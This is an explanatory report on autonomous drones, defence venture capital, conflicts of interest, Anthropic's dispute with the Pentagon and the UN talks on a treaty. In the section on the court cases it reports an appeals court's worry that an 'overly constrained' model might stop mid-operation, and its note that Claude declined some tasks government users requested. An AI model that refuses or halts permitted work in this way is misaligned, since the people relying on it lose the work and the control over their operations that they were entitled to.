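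The closest thing to a common standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these voluntary principles, every company, including an investor, should look for harm that it might cause or contribute to, and use its influence where a business partner causes harm. If a drone kills bus passengers because of a fault that its maker knew about, the maker has contributed to the deaths. An investor with 0.2% of the shares probably has not, but its investment links it to the deaths, so it should still press for a remedy. If it has too little influence, it should try to gain more, for instance by joining other shareholders, and consider selling its shares if that fails.

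There is little sign that the industry sets its own limits. Amnesty International wrote to 22 arms companies for a 2019 report and found that none could properly explain how it checked for human rights risks. Many replied, in effect, that this was the job of the governments that license their exports. In 2021 Amnesty looked at the largest venture capital firms and concluded that almost all lacked adequate human rights checks. The 2021 study covered technology investing in general, and both studies predate the current boom in defence funding. Amnesty is also a campaigning organisation, though the companies could have rebutted its findings by publishing their procedures.

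### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The best-known attempt by a supplier to set its own limits came from Anthropic, which does not make weapons. It develops the AI model Claude, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

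According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He wrote that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The order also records that at a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to give way. Otherwise, he would label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

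Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. The formal designation followed in early March under two laws. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, no other American company had received such a designation by September 2026. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, DC, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

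| Date in 2026 | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's actions | |
| 8 April | | Appeals court refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Appeals court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation, and that an official wrote "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed it. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its views on regulating AI (Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply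 chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The judges also disagreed about the danger. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, raised the possibility that an "overly constrained" model could shut down in the middle of an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Lin found that Anthropic cannot change, watch or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. Her finding resolves the worry about a remote shutdown, but it does not fully answer Katsas, because Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests, which it can do without any signal from the company. His court noted that Claude had more than once declined tasks that government users asked for. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and it could look for refusals then.

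Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Claude therefore remained barred from Pentagon systems in the autumn, while Lin's ruling lifted the wider ban that covered other agencies and contractors' unrelated business. An appeal in the California case was still pending in October. In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full Washington court to take the case, because that court had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

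Anthropic's contract terms would have restrained the Pentagon less than the dispute suggests. Anthropic could not technically enforce them or see how the military used Claude, so it would have had to trust the Pentagon to comply. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms also did not deprive the military of AI. OpenAI and xAI accepted those terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*.

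### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The Pentagon argued that Anthropic's restrictions were unnecessary because law and military policy already covered them. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon did not want AI for weapons "that operate without human involvement" (WFMD). But a commander who chooses the area where a drone hunts for targets is involved in what it does there, so Anthropic's terms might have ruled out uses that Directive 3000.09 permits now or might permit after its rewrite.

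The government's stronger argument is about who has the authority to decide. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and officials may know things about a threat that a supplier does not. A vendor's managers could also have other objections, such as to helping a particular ally. The Pentagon's best evidence came from a negotiating meeting in December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. No army could sensibly agree to call a supplier during an attack. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wrote that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

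Anthropic's defenders accept much of this. A group of former national security officials told the Washington court that the government could end the contract if it preferred another product, but could not punish the company for its beliefs (Society for the Rule of Law). Several investors, including Omidyar Network and the Nathan Cummings Foundation, backed a brief for Anthropic, listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Another argument for company limits is practical, since a maker often knows better than its customer where a product fails.

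Both sides therefore agree that a company may decline government work and that the government may buy elsewhere. They disagree about whether a company may attach conditions to what it sells the government, and about what the government may do to a company that insists on them. Conditions that both sides sign in advance are much easier to defend than a veto during operations, because officials can read them and refuse the deal. As for the government's response, losing a contract worth up to $200 million is an ordinary commercial risk, but Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions.

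The case for letting suppliers refuse gets weaker as more of them refuse. If one company declines, the Pentagon can hire another, so the limit barely changes what the military can do. If every capable company declined, the limit would work, but a few executives would in effect have set national policy without a vote. Congress could avoid both outcomes by writing the limit into law, but it has been reluctant to do so.

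Few drone makers could follow Anthropic's example. Anthropic could survive losing its largest military customer because most of its customers are civilian. A start-up that sells only weapons has no civilian revenue to fall back on, and its investors will have seen how the Pentagon treated Anthropic for refusing.

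## Do investors and founders shape the policy they profit from?

Investors and founders can try to shape government rules by lobbying, arguing in public, advising officials or becoming officials themselves. People with money in weapons companies clearly have access to the officials who buy weapons, but the evidence that this access changed any particular decision is much weaker.

### How venture capital could change military norms

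Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, has written the best-known version of the critics' argument. It starts with "blitzscaling", Silicon Valley's word for growing fast enough to dominate a market, even at the price of waste and mistakes. Schwarz (2025), in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, argues that venture funds need this kind of growth from weapons companies, and that armed forces which buy from them may take on their investors' appetite for speed and risk. Together with the claims of other critics, the argument has four steps:

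1. A venture fund needs a few of its companies to become enormous, and a weapons company can do that only if governments buy far more, and sooner.
2. Investors and founders therefore have reason to argue that the threat is urgent, that buying is too slow and that the rules are too strict.
3. Officials come to agree, and change how they buy, test and use weapons.
4. The new weapons create pressure for wars in which to try them.

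Recent buyers of Anduril shares will do well only if its sales grow many times over. That gives them a motive to argue for policies that would increase those sales, though their arguments may still be right.

It is much harder to prove that investors changed officials' minds. In Asia Times, Schwarz calls venture firms political as well as financial players because they need defence organisations to adopt the technology industry's habits. Some recent policy resembles what she describes. Hegseth's counter-drone memos and AI strategy, for example, treat delay as a danger in itself. But he could have reached that view by watching the war in Ukraine.

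Ukraine is a difficult case for Schwarz's theory. Its weapons start-ups receive very little venture capital, yet its army buys drones faster and with fewer safeguards than the American army does. War can therefore change military norms without venture capital. Schwarz's argument could still be right about countries at peace, where investors may spread practices that Ukraine adopted out of necessity. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

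Her deeper worry, in the policy brief *Beware the Hype*, is that a "move fast and break things" ethos does not belong in organisations that use technology to make life-and-death decisions. The Air Force's drone wingmen show that the military can move fast while keeping competition and taking some care. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office are a better example of what worries her, but Hegseth ordered them, and no public record shows an investor asking for them.

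Shana Marshall (2023) makes a harsher case in *The Military Industrial Venture Capital Complex*, calling today's venture capitalists "amoral megalomaniacs". The Quincy Institute's *How VC is Busting the Military Industrial Complex* (2024) makes the case more calmly, predicting that new weapons will create demand for places to test them in battle, at home and abroad. The page from the institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, opens with the same words as Marshall's paper, so the two should count as one argument. Companies have used Ukraine to improve their drones, but Russia started that war, and neither text shows that investors' money has caused a war.

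Marshall also accepts that the connection is old, since the first American venture capital firm set out to profit from technologies developed for the Second World War. In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) cites the philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote in 1933 that military and economic aims were inseparable in modern war. But the amount of money and the number of founders with direct access to government have changed.

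### Making the case in public

Founders openly argue for more urgency. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, predicts missiles made in car factories and battles underground (Terrill, 2026, *Anduril's Palmer Luckey envisions missiles made in car factories, underground battles*). Making missiles in car factories would suit Anduril, which advertises its Barracuda missiles as simple enough to build with common tools. In September 2026 Luckey gave a keynote speech at a defence forum in Taiwan, which buys Anduril's drones.

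He is not alone. Project Ploughshares' *Venture Capital and the Militarization of Innovation* describes Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, as a regular at high-profile defence gatherings. It also cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who warns that Western governments must innovate faster or lose their technological lead to China. Schmidt has financed his own drone company.

Schwarz objects to "hyperbolic" claims by firms that want contracts. Helsing's hit rate for its HX-2 drone in trials was far higher than the one Welt reported from Ukraine. A minister who heard only Helsing's figure would greatly overestimate how well the drone works in combat.

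On the other hand, GAO, which has no financial stake, agrees that the Pentagon buys too slowly. Luckey also co-founded Anduril in 2017, when many technology investors avoided weapons, so he probably held his views before they made him much money. But hardly anyone is paid to argue that a drone needs another year of testing. The Pentagon's testing office used to make some of those arguments, and it now has about half its former staff.

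### What lobbying figures count

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organisations that spend more than a minimum amount lobbying Congress or senior officials to report that spending every quarter. The newcomers report spending less than established contractors. In the early 2020s, Lockheed Martin reported more than $12 million a year, and Anduril no more than a few million.

The newcomers may well spend more on lobbying relative to their size. Anduril's 2025 revenue was about 3% of Lockheed's, so a lobbying budget one tenth as large as Lockheed's would be more than three times as large per dollar of sales. One would expect such spending from a company whose valuation depends on future orders.

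Reported lobbying spending omits much of what founders and funds do to influence policy. People who spend less than a fifth of their time working for a client on lobbying generally do not have to register, and speeches, newspaper articles and gifts to think tanks do not count. Founders who advise the defence secretary can make their case directly, so they have less need of a lobbyist. Reports also list the topics a firm lobbied on but give only one spending total, so a fund such as Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in cryptocurrency and AI as well as weapons, can file a correct report without revealing how much it spent on defence lobbying.

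### People who move between companies and the Pentagon

In 2025 President Trump chose Michael Obadal, an Anduril executive, for under secretary of the Army, the service's second-highest civilian post. The Intercept (2025) reported that Obadal declined to sell his Anduril shares, which he valued at between $250,000 and $500,000. Anduril's most recent valuation was then $14 billion. At the October 2026 price, the same shares would be worth roughly five times as much, after allowing for dilution. The Senate confirmed Obadal later in 2025, and in March 2026 the Army gave Anduril the enterprise agreement worth up to $20 billion. No public evidence connects him to that decision, and the law would have required him to stay out of it if he still held shares. But other senior Pentagon officials commonly sell their shares to avoid such conflicts.

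In August 2026, three Democratic senators and a Democratic congressman asked the Pentagon's inspector general, Platte Moring, to examine several other cases. Their letter describes three senior people (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

| Person | Pentagon role | Private interest, according to the lawmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Feinberg | Deputy secretary | He founded Cerberus, an investment firm. He sold his stake but kept the right to pass it to trusts for his adult children. |
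| George Kollitides | Runs the Economic Defense Unit, which has a role in $200 billion of investment decisions | He used to lead Cerberus's defence business and may keep outside work. |
| Emil Michael | Under secretary, in charge of AI | He held between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI stock when the Pentagon gave Elon Musk's company a contract worth up to $200 million, and later sold at a $24 million profit. |

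Michael's case is the most direct of these, because he oversaw the Pentagon's AI work while holding shares in a company that the Pentagon hired. He sold the shares after the Office of Government Ethics ordered the sale. He also led the talks with Anthropic. Three companies that Cerberus owns have won contracts for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, and the general in charge of it reports to Feinberg. A mistake in the letter weakens a further charge. The letter dates another contract for one of those companies, Stratolaunch, to February 2025, before Feinberg took office, but its footnote cites an announcement from February 2026.

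Ties between the Pentagon and its contractors did not start with venture capital. Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defence secretary, had been on the board of Raytheon, a prime contractor, and Warren criticised conflicts of interest in his investment office too, Common Dreams reported. GAO found that the 14 largest contractors employed 1,718 former senior and purchasing officials from the Pentagon in 2019. Some movement between industry and government is also useful, since an official who has built a drone can more easily spot a bad sales pitch.

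### Investors close to the president

Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in 1789 Capital, a venture firm that has invested in both Anduril and Musk's SpaceX. He and his brother Eric also invest through a second firm, American Ventures. The lawmakers, citing a Washington Post investigation, wrote that the two firms had backed at least 15 defence companies. After the firms became involved, those companies received $3.2 billion in government awards and options for another $3.1 billion.

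The lawmakers credit SpaceX with $2.1 billion since 1789 Capital invested, Anduril with $1 billion, and Vulcan Elements, a small maker of magnets for drones and radars, with a $620 million loan. The three add up to $3.7 billion, more than the total for all the companies, so the awards must have been counted in more than one way. SpaceX had already held large government contracts for many years and would presumably have won new ones under any president.

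Vulcan is a more troubling case than SpaceX. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital approved its largest loan ever for the start-up about three months after 1789 Capital invested. The lawmakers cite a ProPublica report that Peter Navarro, a White House official and friend of Trump Jr., pushed the loan through. The office said in reply to earlier questions that it was "committed to upholding the highest ethical standards", but did not explain how it had decided.

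Some of the other awards have at least two possible innocent explanations. The Pentagon has been buying more from start-ups of every kind, and competent investors pick companies that are likely to win contracts anyway. PsiQuantum, a quantum computing company on the lawmakers' list, had worked with an Air Force laboratory since 2022, three years before 1789 Capital invested. A fair test would compare the companies 1789 Capital backed with similar ones it considered and turned down, but funds do not publish the deals they decline.

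A family tie could affect decisions without anybody giving an order. An official who must decide whether to cancel a late drone contract, and who knows that the president's son owns part of the company, may reasonably fear for their job and leave the contract alone. An inspector general would find no document showing this influence.

### Anduril in October 2026

All of these concerns met in the space of about two weeks.

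| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Hegseth announces Project Meridian, with Luckey as one of its three directors, and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command |
| 6 October | Trump announces a new Anduril shipyard in Maryland, backed by a Navy contract worth up to $2.9 billion |
| 13 October | Anduril opens the tender offer that values it at about $90 billion |
| 15 October | CNBC asks Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, about Luckey's ties to the administration |

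Project Meridian is a study of the weapons and technologies that American forces will need. Anduril received no contract through it. Stanciuc (2026) reports that Luckey, Musk and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House, must deliver a public report and a classified annex by 28 January 2027. Emil Michael will commission the work through a partner organisation that Hegseth's memo does not name.

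Hegseth's reassurance that the project was "not about developing new strategies or new policies" is narrow, because in his memo he asks the directors to propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding what they recommend. He also lists autonomy and robotics, both of which Anduril sells, among the fields that will change war. McQue and Bowman (2026), in *Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey's new Pentagon roles raise ethics worries*, pointed out that SpaceX and Anduril could benefit.

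If the study persuaded the Pentagon to redirect 1% of the $344 billion it has requested for research, development and testing in 2027, the shift would be $3.4 billion, about one and a half times Anduril's 2025 revenue. Anduril would get only part of that money, and perhaps not soon. In *Reshaping Defense*, a CSIS analysis, Cancian (2026) expects each of Hegseth's latest initiatives to be a long process. The Autonomous Warfare Command could buy whatever Meridian recommends if Congress gives it purchasing powers.

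The shipyard contract is less troubling than it first appears. It came six days after Luckey's appointment, and the White House promoted it on a call with reporters alongside Anduril's president, Chris Brose. But Brose said the company had been talking to the administration and the Navy for most of the past two years (Harper, 2026, *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*), so Meridian cannot explain how the deal began. Anduril is investing $3.7 billion of its own money, more than the Navy's maximum, and the Navy will pay for demonstrated production (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anduril to build $3.7bn Baltimore shipyard for Navy submarine parts*). The yard will make parts for crewed submarines, so the contract offers little evidence about autonomous weapons.

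A Pentagon spokesperson said of the timing, "There's really nothing to see here". Dina reported that Schimpf told CNBC, "We win based on the merits". His claim is easiest to defend where rivals had a real chance to win, as they did with the Army's command system and the drone wingmen. They had no such chance at the $20 billion Army agreement, so there is no way to know how Anduril would have done in a competition for it.

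Winning a contract on the merits would not rule out a conflict of interest, because a company can win a fair contest that its founder helped to design. If Meridian recommends large numbers of cheap autonomous aircraft, Anduril may have the best one, but the decision that mattered will have been to buy cheap autonomous aircraft instead of something else. Officials can reduce the problem by taking advice from several companies with different products. Meridian's directors include the founders of two large suppliers and no one from a prime contractor, though other industry, academic and policy experts will support them.

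The lawmakers wrote their letter before all this, and in it they complained that Moring had declined to investigate four earlier matters. In May 2025, 42 Democrats had made a similar request about Musk's role in Golden Dome, after SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril emerged as frontrunners for some of the work, Taylor and Stone reported for Reuters. As of early December 2026, no inspector general or congressional committee appears to have opened an inquiry into Meridian or the shipyard contract.

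### The older influence of the prime contractors

Defenders of the new companies say that critics should be watching the established contractors instead. *Profits of War* (2025), written by William Hartung and Stephen Semler for the Quincy Institute and Brown University's Costs of War project, calculates that five of these contractors received $771 billion in Pentagon contracts from 2020 to 2024. That averages $154 billion a year, about 70 times Anduril's 2025 revenue. Mergers since the early 1990s have reduced 51 prime contractors to those five. They have more lobbyists and former officials than the new companies, and factories in far more congressional districts, which makes their programmes very hard to cancel.

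This is a good reason to want new entrants, since competition is healthier when Lockheed can lose. But it is a weaker answer to the charge about influence, because Anduril is building some of the same advantages. The company plans 3,100 jobs at its Maryland yard, and the state has offered incentives worth up to 13% of the private investment, or about $480 million. A member of Congress from the area will find it as hard to vote against Anduril as others do to vote against Lockheed.

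Ordinary investors have a financial interest in arms sales too. Phenomenal World (2026) reports that asset managers' holdings in the arms industry have nearly tripled in a decade. But a pension saver who owns a little Lockheed stock through an index fund does not sit on a Pentagon study.

### What the conflict and disclosure rules leave out

The main US conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for officials to take part in a matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. It also binds special government employees, who may keep private jobs while working part-time for the government, as House Oversight Democrats (2025) stressed when they objected to Musk's earlier role. To comply, an official can sell the conflicting asset, stay out of the decision or obtain a waiver.

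The exceptions cover much of what worries the critics. The law does not apply to the president, and it does not count adult children's investments as an official's own. It covers "particular" matters, such as one company's contract, but usually not broad policy. A recommendation to buy Anduril's jet would probably be covered, but one to invest more in robotics might not be. If Luckey and Musk work for Meridian's partner organisation rather than the government, the law may not apply to them at all.

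Ordinary purchasing rules also generally bar a company that writes the specifications for a purchase from competing to supply it. This restriction is unlikely to cover a broad study, and the rules don't apply to "other transaction" agreements. The Senate committee's draft defence bill included a code of conduct for staff of the Office of Strategic Capital. The committee also considered prohibiting the office from buying shares in companies in which the president, cabinet members or their families hold a stake.

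Outsiders can check these conflicts more easily when a company trades on a stock exchange.

| | Listed company, such as Lockheed | Private company, such as Anduril |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Audited every year, with quarterly updates | Usually none in public |
| Dependence on one customer | Must disclose any that supplies 10% or more of revenue | No public disclosure |
| Large shareholders | Must identify themselves above 5% | Generally need not |
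| Share sales by executives | Public within two business days | No public disclosure |
| New money raised | Detailed public filings | A short form that gives the amount but no valuation |

Federal officials file financial disclosures that list their assets, and those of their spouses and dependent children, in broad ranges of value. These filings would show some of what Anduril does not have to publish. When the company let current and former employees sell shares in October, for instance, it did not have to name the sellers, but any seller who had become a senior Pentagon official would have had to report the sale.

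## What international limits exist, and why is there no treaty?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others accept. In November 2026 the United States and Russia opposed opening treaty negotiations, and the members settled for two more years of drafting. For now, the limits come mainly from international humanitarian law, the general law of armed conflict, which applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others.

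### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law gives duties to people and governments, not machines. The ICRC stresses that even when a drone picks its own target, the person who decided to launch it remains accountable. But that person has to judge whether the attack is lawful without knowing what the drone will hit, or exactly when and where.

| Rule | What it requires | What it means for a drone that hunts trucks |
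|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Attack only combatants and military objectives | Anything in the search area that might trigger a strike must be a lawful target |
| Proportionality | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | The commander must estimate the harm around trucks that nobody has found yet |
| Precautions | Check targets, choose the means that best spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful | Most checks must happen before launch, because jamming may stop anyone calling the drone back |
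| Legal review | Check whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all of its uses | Lawyers need test results for the software, and new ones after an important update |

Distinction is easiest to respect when the target is military by nature, like a tank, a radar or a warship. A bus or a hotel becomes a lawful target only in particular circumstances, such as when soldiers are using it. A bus that takes soldiers to the front in the morning and carries families in the afternoon has the same shape and heat on both trips, so a drone that matches shapes cannot detect when the bus stops being a target. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine, and is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, with one that targets utility trucks taken over by soldiers, and could easily strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

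People are harder to classify than vehicles. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected from attack. Governments do not agree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to talk. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to fire it. The ICRC therefore finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that select people as targets would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

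Companies have published little evidence that their software can reliably recognise surrender. If it could, supporters of autonomy would have a strong argument that frightened soldiers also shoot people who are trying to surrender, whereas a machine with no life to lose could wait.

The ICRC also argues that some weapons are probably unlawful however carefully a commander uses them. Its examples are weapons whose software can change after launch and swarms that behave in ways nobody programmed, because the user can predict their effects only as probabilities. This may go too far, since gunners also know roughly how widely their shells will scatter but not where each one will land. The better distinction is that armies have measured the scatter of shells for over a century, while a drone's error rate may change with the weather, the enemy's decoys or the latest update. A commander who has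 no test results for towns full of tractors cannot honestly say that an attack on such a town will be lawful.

Lawyers also disagree about what counts as a single attack, which can decide whether a strike is proportionate. Suppose a commander sends 20 drones after 20 supply trucks. Scouts have reported that one truck usually parks beside a market, where a strike would kill about 15 civilians. Averaged over the whole operation, that is 0.75 deaths per truck, which the commander might consider acceptable during a major offensive. The ICRC treats each selection and strike as a separate attack that begins when somebody activates the weapon. Under that view, the strike at the market needs its own justification, and the commander should probably leave the market out of the search area. Some governments instead weigh the military advantage of the attack as a whole.

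The main dispute about precautions is over the word "feasible", because the law requires only precautions that are practically possible. A government could argue that if jamming makes supervision impossible, the law does not require it. The ICRC answers that a user who cannot intervene later must account for foreseeable changes beforehand, which is possible only with strict limits on the type of target, the area and the time. A commander may also have another weapon that someone can supervise.

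Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires member countries to review new weapons. The United States never joined it, though the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. Few governments are known to have a regular review procedure, and those that do rarely publish the results. Reviewers also rely heavily on test data from the manufacturer, which has a financial interest in the sale.

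The law is weakest when an attack kills civilians by mistake. War crimes generally require intent or recklessness, so if a carefully tested drone hits a bus, the strike may not be a crime. The government that launched the drone may owe compensation, but the victims' families would have trouble collecting it.

### Twelve years of talks

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons. They banned blinding lasers this way in 1995. The latest protocol, from 2003, covers unexploded munitions left behind after wars.

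Experts from member states first met to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014. At a review conference in 2016, the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions about using weapons. The next review conference, in 2021, agreed only to keep talking, Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate ‘killer robots’* (2021) reported.

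In 2023 the members gave the GGE a more practical task: to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Governments would draft the rules first and argue later about whether they were binding. The group's Dutch chair revised the draft over the next three years. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026).

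The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" by themselves. This is close to the Pentagon's definition, so agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is may not be the main obstacle. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the version of July 2026. That version would:

- prohibit using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires;
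- require human judgement and control, with specific measures to put this into practice;
- require tests in realistic and varied conditions;
- require the weapon's behaviour to be predictable, traceable and explainable.

The ICRC thought the July draft strong enough to start negotiations but objected that it did not ban weapons that target people directly. The draft had also lost a clause, present in the versions of May and December 2025, that restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Such a clause could decide which products are legal. A drone that targets a particular model of tank would satisfy it, but one that targets ordinary trucks would not, even over an otherwise empty battlefield.

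The GGE finished its work in early September. Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, called the result a first success, with about 130 states in agreement. According to an automatic UN transcript, Turkey's delegate told the chair that the group had reached "the threshold of consensus". However, nobody had settled the legal force of the text.

UN General Assembly resolutions can show how much support there is for limits, but they are not binding. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW to begin negotiations on an instrument. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude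 by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution.

### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November, after overnight negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They asked for 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days a year for two years. The table compares these proposals with the result reported by Jurist.

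| | Seven countries' proposal | Schialer's draft, 23 October | Agreed on 21 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Negotiate a protocol | Draft an international instrument |
| Deadline | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Legal force | Binding on states that join | Binding on states that join | To be decided after the drafting |

At the halfway point, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That is a better measure of support for a treaty than the 163 votes in New York, because the UN resolution asked for "an instrument", which could be voluntary. The campaigners' list did not include at least 65 states that voted for the resolution, or at least 30 CCW members.

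The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The conference adopted a mandate that did not specify an outcome, which Stop Killer Robots had urged states beforehand to reject as "a meaningless waste of resources".

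The Swiss have a point, because the GGE will now write the instrument itself instead of a list of its possible elements. But governments have disagreed for years about whether the rules should be binding, and when that question returns in 2028, the United States and Russia will still be able to block binding rules. The GGE is supposed to recommend a legal form, but it also works by consensus.

Even a good result would take years to have legal effect. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states accept it. The ban on blinding lasers took nearly three years from adoption to entry into force, and the 2003 protocol took three. If the members adopted a protocol at the end of 2028, it would probably bind its first members in about 2031, when someone who bought Anduril shares in May 2026 might hope to sell them.

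Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within days its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by majority vote. Canada led the process that produced the landmine treaty, and Norway led the one that produced the cluster munitions treaty. After the 2021 conference failed, UNA-UK published a comparison with those two treaties. A treaty made this way could be stronger because opponents could not dilute it, but the countries with the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably not join.

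### What governments and the ICRC want

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, with limits on time, area and scale, and with effective human supervision. A ship's missile defence would probably meet these limits. A drone searching a town for trucks after its control link is jammed would not, because the trucks may be civilian, people live there and nobody can supervise it.

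On 24 November, three days after the Geneva conference, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric addressed the UN Security Council. The title of her speech (ICRC, 2026) is a warning against putting warfare "beyond the limits of human control".

The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2023 it launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. American officials have long argued that existing law covers these weapons, and that more precise machines could reduce civilian deaths. A voluntary guideline is also easier to change as the technology develops. These are reasonable arguments for flexibility, but they apply less well to the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, which does not depend on any particular technology. American officials also know that a treaty would restrain governments that comply more than those that cheat,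 and a drone's software is very hard to inspect.

Russia holds that existing international humanitarian law is sufficient. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the GGE must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. It cited that paper at the November conference and also raised procedural objections there. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine, so its confidence in existing law is unlikely to reassure many governments.

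China has taken a middle position. In 2018 it spoke in favour of banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. It defines unacceptable weapons so narrowly that it can support a ban in principle without giving up much, though any agreed prohibition could become a starting point for a wider one.

India has called a binding treaty premature. It voted against the General Assembly's 2023 resolution but was not among the five opponents in October 2026. Indian diplomats have warned against stigmatising a technology that also has civilian uses, and they want any rules to come from the CCW, where India has a veto. India's disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours probably influence its position more than any company's interests do.

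Donald Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*.

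Even if both governments were sincere, the commitment could allow autonomous weapons, since a commander who only chooses a drone's search area is still involved. The two countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was narrower and clearer. Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. A similar statement about conventional weapons would have to specify whether a person must choose each target, which Washington has avoided settling in its own rules.

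### What a treaty would change for a company

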